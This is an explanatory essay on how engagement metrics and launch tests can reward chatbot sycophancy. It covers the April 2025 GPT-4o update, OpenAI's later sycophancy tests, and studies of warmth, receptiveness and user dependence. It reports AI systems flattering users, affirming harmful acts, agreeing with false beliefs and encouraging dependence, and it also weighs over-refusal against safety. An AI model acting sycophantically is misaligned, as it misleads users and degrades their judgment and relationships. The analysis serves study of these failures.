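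That may be adequate in training, where more weight on safety can offset the bias, but it is less adequate for a release gate. Suppose a company requires every new version to pass a safety test and match the old version's P[Love] score. An intervention that makes the chatbot refuse more harmful requests gets no credit for exceeding the safety requirement but loses points on P[Love] for each refusal, so it could fail the gate for refusing requests it should refuse. Running the two checks side by side, as Han and colleagues recommend, doesn't solve this unless the P[Love] check leaves out prompts that deserve a refusal.

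*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) dealt with the same bias by checking whether users' complaints were fair. The researchers took conversations from WildChat, a large public collection, and had a language model judge from each follow-up message how satisfied the user was with the previous reply. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% gave no clear verdict, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some of the negative ones came from users whose requests the chatbot had rightly refused. The researchers used a language model to find these cases and corrected about 572 of roughly 186,000 labels before training their reward model.

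They then trained a reward model without the correction and tested both on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Random guessing would pick the better reply half the time.

| | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts, where refusing is better | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless prompts, where answering is better | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model did much worse than chance on sensitive prompts because it had learned to score the reply that complied higher. A group of complaints that makes up 0.3% of the data would push a chatbot trained on those scores toward answering requests it should refuse.

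However, the correction lowered accuracy on harmless prompts by 25 points, meaning that the corrected reward model more often preferred an unnecessary refusal. Somebody who judged the two models only on over-refusal would reject the correction. The corrected model is clearly better on an equal average of both kinds of prompt, at about 81% against 63%, but that average assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

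The large effect of so few labels is also surprising. Leaving out a different step, which added examples of implied approval, cut accuracy on sensitive prompts from 90.4% to 68.3%. Leaving out both this step and the refusal check gave 39.7%, higher than leaving out the refusal check alone. Peng and colleagues take the results as a sign that how a reward model handles refusal is fragile. The results may also vary considerably between training runs, which would make the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

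The two teams probably got different results from filtering partly because they used different signals. When a user writes "why won't you answer me?", someone can check that complaint against the request. A missing heart provides almost no information, since 99.9% of replies don't get one. Meta could delete some refusals from its data, but it had no particular set of unfair complaints to correct, and the model still learned from the remaining data that warm, obliging replies get hearts.

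### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta found its problems during an A/B test, but OpenAI's best-known problem of this kind passed an A/B test before release. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, then the default model, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

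OpenAI gave its own account of the failure in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users gave to replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the same arithmetic as in Meta's experiment, where safety kept its weight of 0.3 but its share of the total fell from 30% to 23% as the weight on hearts rose. (OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

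Before the launch, the update went through four kinds of review. Automated tests covered subjects such as math, coding and chat. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused mostly on harm by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it felt, which the company calls a vibe check. A small share of users tried the update in an A/B test that recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

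OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test of the update looked good, but some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and instructed the model to avoid it in its guidelines. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions when the metrics were favorable. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

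To be released, the update had to meet a safety requirement, and users had to like it at least as much as the old version. It met both conditions, so a stricter margin or a heavier weight on harm would not have stopped it. The harm metric did not measure flattery, the update's most serious fault. Flattery probably also improved the counterweight metric, user approval, because it tends to please people. Experiments on why users prefer agreeable answers give some support for this, but OpenAI wrote only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

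Restoring the earlier version was a safety intervention, but that version had done worse on the A/B measures because users in the test liked the update. If OpenAI had judged the rollback by the rule it used to approve the launch, it would have had to keep the sycophantic model.

### Return rates and the version called "HH"

OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" without specifying them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, fills in some of the detail. It reported that the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important yardstick by April 2025. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

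By their account, the company made many candidate versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety for A/B tests. Four employees told the newspaper that users in those tests preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check and found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and too quick to validate the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the performance metrics prevailed over the team's assessment.

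The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that happened before the launch, as the article's order of events suggests, the people doing the vibe check had identified the problem by name. Either way, the rule gave their objection no fixed weight, and the people in charge could set it aside.

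The newspaper's account also complicates OpenAI's first explanation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement issued around the time of the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Looking further ahead is sensible, but a longer-term measure can still favor a flattering model if people come back for the flattery. HH reportedly won on daily return visits as well as on immediate preferences. The trial may have been too short for anyone to tire of the flattery, and neither account gives its length.

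Many people outside the trial disliked the update immediately. One user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. An A/B average can hide such objections, just as it can hide the harm refusals do to the few people who receive them.

Return rates may also have helped the previous version pass scrutiny. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, OpenAI kept GG because it brought gains in math, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose. Capability was therefore the counterweight to going back one more version, which would have removed more of the flattery.

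### What OpenAI changed, and what it has published since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let volunteers try some updates first.

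This adds a veto to the acceptance rule. A veto can catch a fault that nobody has learned to measure, which is what OpenAI needed in April 2025. But outsiders can't tell when it has been used or how strong an objection has to be, and staff may object to a change in tone only because they are used to the old one. OpenAI has published no threshold for qualitative concerns, and perhaps none is possible. Without one, the promise depends on whether the person deciding is willing to disappoint users who liked the new version.

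Sycophancy had its own metric within a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations designed to elicit sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons at length 0.040 (lower is better).

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, using a random sample of replies. It was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. Measuring sycophancy in live tests improved on the earlier process because the tests now covered the harm as well as users' approval. If the grader used in testing closely resembled the one used in training, the results may somewhat overstate the reduction, because GPT-5 would have been trained to score well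 on a similar measure. The card doesn't compare the reduction with any change in user ratings or return visits, so readers can't tell whether the intervention lowered either.

Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, reportedly told all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue a goal like that and still test for sycophancy, but the goal makes it harder to act on the results.

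OpenAI has since put more emphasis on emotional harm. It had written in the GPT-5 system card that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added baseline tests for emotional reliance and mental health. The company now includes these tests in the evidence it publishes with a new default model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows how such tests now enter a launch decision. It is the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026. The tests simulate long conversations with difficult users, and a grader checks every reply against OpenAI's policies. The table gives the share of replies that broke those policies. The two new models are Sol and the smaller Luna.

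| | Previous default (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% | 8.9% |

For Sol, OpenAI considered only the self-harm result a statistically significant decline. It released the model anyway, noting that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three topics. It said it would keep monitoring and look into why the results differed. On the same self-harm test, Sol did better than the default model of May 2026, which broke the policies in 14.8% of replies.

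As in April 2025, encouraging live results outweighed a warning from another test. This time, however, the live experiment tested for the harm itself, whereas the GPT-4o trial had mostly shown that people liked the model. OpenAI also built the simulated conversations around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so a 9.9% rate there is compatible with a very low rate in ordinary use.

The card doesn't report the size of the live experiment, so readers can't tell how much its result should reassure them. Serious cases are rare. A 2025 OpenAI analysis, cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. If an experiment gave each version to 100,000 people, about 150 in each group would show such signs, and the experiment could reliably detect only an increase of about a third or more. Accepting a version because no increase was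 observed is the same loose standard that Xu and colleagues applied to engagingness, except that here it gives the version the benefit of the doubt on harm.

The GPT-5.6 card reports no separate test for sycophancy. OpenAI may well run one internally, and the tests for mental health and emotional reliance should catch some of the most dangerous flattery. But a model that always told users their bad business ideas had potential, even an idea like a soggy cereal cafe, could pass every safety test in the card.

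## Whether optimizing engagement rewards sycophancy

The GPT-4o update might have been one company's mistake. The more worrying possibility is that measures of what users like regularly favor flattery, so that safety interventions against flattery regularly fail them. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for language models optimized for users' well-being, calls sycophancy "a predictable failure mode". The argument has four premises:

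1. Users rate agreeable replies higher and intend to come back for more.
2. Those ratings, or the return visits, enter training or release decisions.
3. That pressure makes models more sycophantic.
4. The usual harm metrics miss the change, so an intervention against sycophancy shows up only as a cost.

The first two premises are well supported, at least for ratings. The third is true under some conditions, but for measured engagement it still rests mostly on inference. The fourth fits the launch process behind the GPT-4o update, but it is less true now that some developers test for sycophancy.

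### How users rate agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for the first premise in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models three kinds of prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. An LLM judge counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear side.

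On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of the three separate results (48% for advice, 51% for the Reddit posts and 47% for harmful acts), and no ratio can be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was 0% by construction. If so, the models endorsed the action in about 87% of the advice requests, compared with 39% for people.

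Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The table shows how much the sycophantic version moved the average answer on 7-point scales.

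| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
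| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 10%, while the intention to use the chatbot again rose by 13%. People also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, in which 50% of those who got the sycophantic version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

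The effects were smaller in the live chat, the most realistic of the three settings. Willingness to repair fell by little more than a third as much as in the first experiment, but the effect on intended return was about three-quarters as large. So the incentive to flatter shrank less than the harm did, although the people and the disputes also differed.

There are two problems with reading these results as evidence that people prefer sycophancy. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so they can't distinguish liking agreement from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. And in the live chat, some participants were presumably in the right, so the disapproving chatbot would have misjudged them.

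In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. They then chose the one they would most want to continue talking to. Xu and colleagues used almost the same question to measure engagingness in 2020. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

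### How ratings reach developers' decisions

The second premise is easier to support. Preference comparisons are a standard way to train reward models, and some companies have also described using approval from live users, as Meta did with hearts and OpenAI with thumbs-up ratings before the GPT-4o update.

There is less evidence about return visits. Outsiders know little about how heavily companies weigh them, beyond Chai's retention tests and the reported role of daily returns in OpenAI's choice of HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues infer from users' preferences that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, but they did not study any developer's decisions.

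### When optimization increases agreement

It seems obvious that training on ratings that favor agreement will produce a more agreeable model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training against a reward model of people's preferences.)

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before training, the model agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects the user. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing replies and M₀ the average over the correcting ones. The new probability of agreeing is

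p × M₁ ÷ (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

Sycophancy rises if M₁ is larger than M₀ and falls if it is smaller. For example, if the model agrees 30% of the time at first and M₁ is twice M₀, it will agree 46% of the time after training. If M₀ is twice M₁, it will agree only 18% of the time. Training has little effect on a model that is already very likely to answer correctly. If it agrees 1% of the time at first, it will agree only 2% of the time after training, even when M₁ is twice M₀.

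Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, as Chai's live chatbot did. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

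The same training can therefore make a model better on average and worse for many users. If 35% of prompts behaved like the first case in the example and 65% like the second, agreement with false beliefs would fall from 30% to about 28% overall but rise by half on the first group. In practice, sycophancy can also rise overall, as Shapira and colleagues found when they compared a model before and after full preference training.

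### What people's comparisons reward

Reward models learn to prefer agreement from people's comparisons of replies, which favor agreement less than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three public datasets on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful reply, Chatbot Arena contains votes by its users, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

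| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The study also distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. Agreement is warranted when a user has the facts right, and gaps were often largest in such cases, at about 14 points for valid factual claims in the first two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter people because annotators generally prefer flattery.

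That conclusion seems right for paid annotators but is less reassuring about live users. On Arena, the gap was 23.4 points when the user's moral claim was invalid, and it rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Arena voters judge replies to their own questions, as do people who leave a heart or a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings are most sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because a rater with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. If so, feedback from live users is close to the worst case for sycophancy. However, they did not test the conjecture, and the three datasets differ in many other ways.

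Even Arena's overall gap of 8.6 points could matter to a team that relies on win rate. A model that was the more agreeable one whenever the two replies differed in agreeableness would win 28.4% of comparisons that way, plus half of the 51.8% where the replies are equally agreeable, for a win rate of 54.3%. If agreeableness itself causes the preference, that is a lead of 30 rating points over an otherwise equal opponent. Giving up that lead would break the example 20-point floor from the discussion of win rates.

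LLM judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against 20 such rubrics and against 20 that favored the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge.

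Three points is a modest difference, and the team had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. But the gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500, and was still growing when training stopped.

The largest effect in the study came without any training, when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A company that gives its chatbot a memory to keep users could therefore make it more sycophantic even without training it on user ratings. The GPT-4o update also included better use of memory, so the thumbs-up signal may not have been the only cause of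 its sycophancy.

### Training for warmth

Companies also give chatbots warm personalities. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how that affects accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer in tone without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

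| Prompt | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with the user's false belief | 11 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The abstract speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.)

The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no opinion, so most of the 11-point increase in errors for false beliefs is not sycophancy in the strict sense. The false belief seems to add roughly 4 points. Still, a chatbot that makes more errors when the user is sad is a poor choice for the people most likely to want a warm one.

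To check that retraining alone hadn't damaged the models, the team trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before, so warmth probably caused most of the damage.

This supports a claim close to the third premise but not the premise itself, because nobody in the experiment optimized for ratings or engagement. The models learned to imitate a style, which also made them more likely to agree with users. A team can therefore end up with a sycophantic model by choosing a personality that users should like, even if its reward model doesn't favor agreement.

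Results from some current models suggest that developers can resist the pressure toward sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) presented moral disputes to models twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account of other people. A score of 0.5 means the model's verdict did not depend on who was telling the story, and a higher score means it leaned toward the user. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 0.47 and 0.50, showing no bias toward the user, while the open-weight Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Isley and colleagues point out that the test covers only one way of deferring to a user.

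### Ratings are not engagement

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say they prefer. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured participants' stated intention to return, right after a single reply or conversation with a chatbot they had no reason to use again.

Shapira and colleagues' formula applies to any reward, including one given when the user sends another message or visits again. Nobody knows whether replies that agree with the user get more of that reward than replies that correct them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has some relevant data from people who had very long and frequent conversations with chatbots, in some cases tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for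 more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas also predicted longer conversations.

These are correlations among unusually heavy users. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will write a lot regardless of how it replies, and will also prompt more romantic messages from it. The results fit the argument, but they would look much the same if the user's state of mind drove both how much they write and how the chatbot replies.

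Optimizing conversation length, however, could discourage sycophancy, even while optimizing return visits encourages it. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed the situation enough. A user who feels that way may close the app, while one who meets disagreement may stay to argue. Earlier results from Chai's reward models also showed that conversation length and return visits can diverge.

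The trial of HH is the closest thing to a direct test, but it was one case in which several changes were made at once. An A/B test would compare more and less sycophantic versions of an otherwise identical chatbot and count visits over several months. Companies with a live product could easily run one, though they would have to expose some users to a version they suspect is harmful. Until somebody publishes such a test, the third premise is an inference for retention, and it is uncertain whether sycophancy makes conversations longer or shorter.

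### When the benefit is invisible

The warmth study also bears on the fourth premise. The warm models refused harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test, about as often as the originals. They also scored about as well on tests of broad knowledge and math, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A team that used harmful compliance as its harm metric would have seen almost no change when the models became warm, or when it later undid the training.

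An intervention against sycophancy lowers such a team's counterweight metric without changing its harm metric, so no acceptance rule can favor it. Changing the margin or the weight on harm would not help, as with the GPT-4o update.

The premise is weaker where answers can be checked. The warm models did worse on ordinary factual questions, so a team that tracked accuracy on such questions would have noticed a problem, though perhaps not its cause. Cheng and colleagues found people less willing to apologize in the context of personal advice, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Developers can partly address this by measuring sycophancy directly, as OpenAI began to do with GPT-5.

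An intervention can also discourage users from returning while doing little to help them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict. Some of them saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their intention to return by 0.15 standard deviations, or by 0.11 in a version that also mentioned harm to relationships. It did not reliably change whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends.

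A team that used intended return as its counterweight would probably drop the banner, and here that looks like the correct decision, though the evidence against the banner is not conclusive. Belief in being right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, but the confidence intervals extend to about 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest, so the banner may have helped a little. Without a measure of people's judgment, the team would have seen only the drop in intended return and could not have told this intervention from a better one.

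### Is it sycophancy or good manners?

Adding a sycophancy metric helps only if it measures the right thing, and Isley and colleagues argue that several common ones don't. Psychologists use "receptiveness" to mean showing that you have understood another person's view and taken it seriously, even while you disagree. A receptive reply acknowledges the other side, hedges, and looks for common ground. Tests for social sycophancy penalize models for much the same features.

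Isley and colleagues scored replies to Reddit posters who were in the wrong, using four published indicators of social sycophancy: validation, indirectness, positivity, and acceptance of the user's framing. Replies that scored as more sycophantic also tended to be more receptive (r = 0.64), although all the model replies in the comparison told the poster that they were in the wrong. The team then had a model rewrite human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

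In a preregistered experiment, 200 participants preferred receptive rewrites of comments to the originals, though both reached the same verdict. They rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher on a 7-point scale, thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them, and would rather take their own problems to the rewrite's author. Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred the rewrites just as clearly, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain the result.

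This changes how to read some of the evidence for the first premise. To make their neutral chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model remove any validating or affirming language, which probably removed some ordinary courtesy along with the sycophancy. The people who chose the sycophantic chatbot because it understood them best may have been partly choosing receptiveness, and might have been just as happy with a chatbot that acknowledged their feelings and then disagreed.

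The results of Cheng and colleagues are harder to attribute to a receptive manner, because their two versions gave opposite verdicts. Their first experiment also varied the tone, and a warm, human-like style had no significant effect of its own on rated quality or participants' intention to return. Warmth isn't the same as receptiveness, but it would probably have made some difference if manner mattered more than substance.

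The objection is most serious for a team that has already decided to act. If the team trains against a metric that mixes the two traits, the model may become curt as well as independent. The counterweight will then fall because users have lost something of value, and the team may wrongly conclude that honesty is unpopular.

Receptiveness can be separated from siding with the user, but not simply by telling a model to be more receptive. When Isley and colleagues gave that instruction, Claude Sonnet 5's score for siding with the user rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When they had each model write its answer first and then rewrite it receptively, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more receptive.

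A team could use this method to remove the agreement while keeping the courtesy. It is unclear how much popularity this would recover. Participants rated receptive rewrites of models' replies only 0.13 points above the originals, apparently because most models are already fairly receptive. The experiment also measured how much politer criticism appealed to onlookers, not to the people being criticized.

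### Users who notice

The other main objection is that flattery loses its effect over time. Most people eventually learn to discount praise from a friend who praises everything. If users did the same with chatbots, a sycophantic version might win a short A/B test but lose users over a year, and optimizing for long-run retention would then protect against sycophancy.

Some users notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Users described testing the chatbot by giving it deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, and asking Claude or Gemini the same question. Many found the constant praise irritating, and some wrote that they no longer trusted the answers. Others wanted the praise, especially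 people who were isolated or dealing with trauma. People who post about sycophancy are hardly typical users, and a complaint on a forum doesn't show that the person stopped using ChatGPT. But users who already check its answers against a competitor could easily switch.

In an experiment reported in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people worked on a task with a chatbot. The group whose chatbot agreed with false claims relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust in the ordinary chatbot rose. However, the task was factual, so users could discover that an answer was wrong. A person told they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never find out otherwise. Cheng and colleagues report that their participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

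In the longest experiment so far, users showed no sign of tiring of sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study in which people assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Throughout the study, those with the sycophantic version rated their conversations as more helpful than those with the neutral version did, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They were also no more likely to drop out, but this is weak evidence about retention because the researchers paid participants and added a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions. Three weeks may also be too short, since a disillusioned subscriber might take months to cancel.

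Even if users punish flattery in the long run, they may punish only the obvious kind. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept a balanced view, and either praised them or stayed neutral in tone. When the chatbot praised people, adopting their opinion made it seem less authentic and reduced their trust, but when its tone was neutral, adopting their opinion had the opposite effect.

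A company that optimized for retention over many months might therefore drop the gushing compliments but keep the agreement. Users would complain less, and the mockery that followed the GPT-4o update would probably not recur. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies that took the user's side damaged people's judgment as much when the tone was flat and machine-like as when it was friendly.

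## Whether return visits show value or dependence

A company that measured retention over many months would still have to decide whether it showed value or dependence. Chai treated it as a success when a reward model raised its day-30 retention by 30%. Cheng and colleagues found that people intended to return to a sycophantic chatbot and treated this as a sign of dependence, a word they put in their paper's title. Neither reading follows from the measurement alone, because people return both to good dictionaries and to slot machines.

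### What separates dependence from habit and reliance

Dependence differs from habit and satisfaction because it displaces a person's judgment, relationships or ability to cope. Someone who opens a chatbot every morning out of habit may hardly notice if it disappears. A satisfied user would miss it, and a user who needs it for work might lose hours, but both could carry on. All three can have the same retention as someone who cannot cope without the chatbot.

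Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a language model rate how dependent users seemed in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Its instructions reduce the distinction to one question: "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" A user who functions normally without the AI scores "none", one who feels some discomfort but copes scores "mild", one who has difficulty functioning scores "moderate", and one who can't function scores "severe". Long conversations, frequent sessions and a preference for the AI on certain tasks don't count as dependence by themselves.

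The question works less well for displaced judgment, because a person who believes every answer can get through an outage by waiting. Researchers who study decision-making test for displaced judgment differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the traditional version of their test, in which people rely on an AI appropriately if they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice.

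A gap between enjoyment and desire is another warning sign. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from psychology between "liking" an experience and "wanting" more of it. The two normally rise and fall together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

Researchers can also use questionnaires to ask people about dependence directly. The Generative AI Dependency Scale, which its developers tested on 1,333 people, includes questions about preoccupation with AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, recommends keeping dependency scores separate from measures of trust and reliance. But the scales may not match what people mean by "dependent". In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who described themselves as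 dependent on AI still disagreed, on average, with the statements in several dependence scales. Either the scales miss milder kinds of dependence, or people say "dependent" to mean they use AI a lot.

### Three users with the same return rate

If three people each use a chatbot on 25 out of 30 days and are all still active on day 30, they count equally toward retention.

One user is a programmer who uses the chatbot to write code. During an outage she is slower and irritated, but she gets her work done. Sharma and colleagues would rate her dependence as "none". They also argue that losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

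That seems right for most programmers, but not for one who can no longer tell whether the code is correct. The chatbot has replaced her judgment, though during a day's outage you would see only a delay in her work. If 90% of its suggestions are correct, a programmer who accepts everything will look much like a careful one most of the time. To tell them apart, you would have to count the wrong suggestions each one catches.

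The second user is a lonely man who talks to the chatbot every evening and to nobody else. If he had nobody to talk to before, the chatbot hasn't displaced anyone and may even help him, though he looks like the clearest case of dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a stranger did. It also cites an experiment in which texting an AI companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

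To judge his case, you would need to know how much contact he had with people before he started using the chatbot, whether he now turns down invitations, whether he is getting more or less lonely, and how he reacts to an outage. If he panics, he is dependent in the sense that he can't cope without the chatbot, even if it never replaced a friend.

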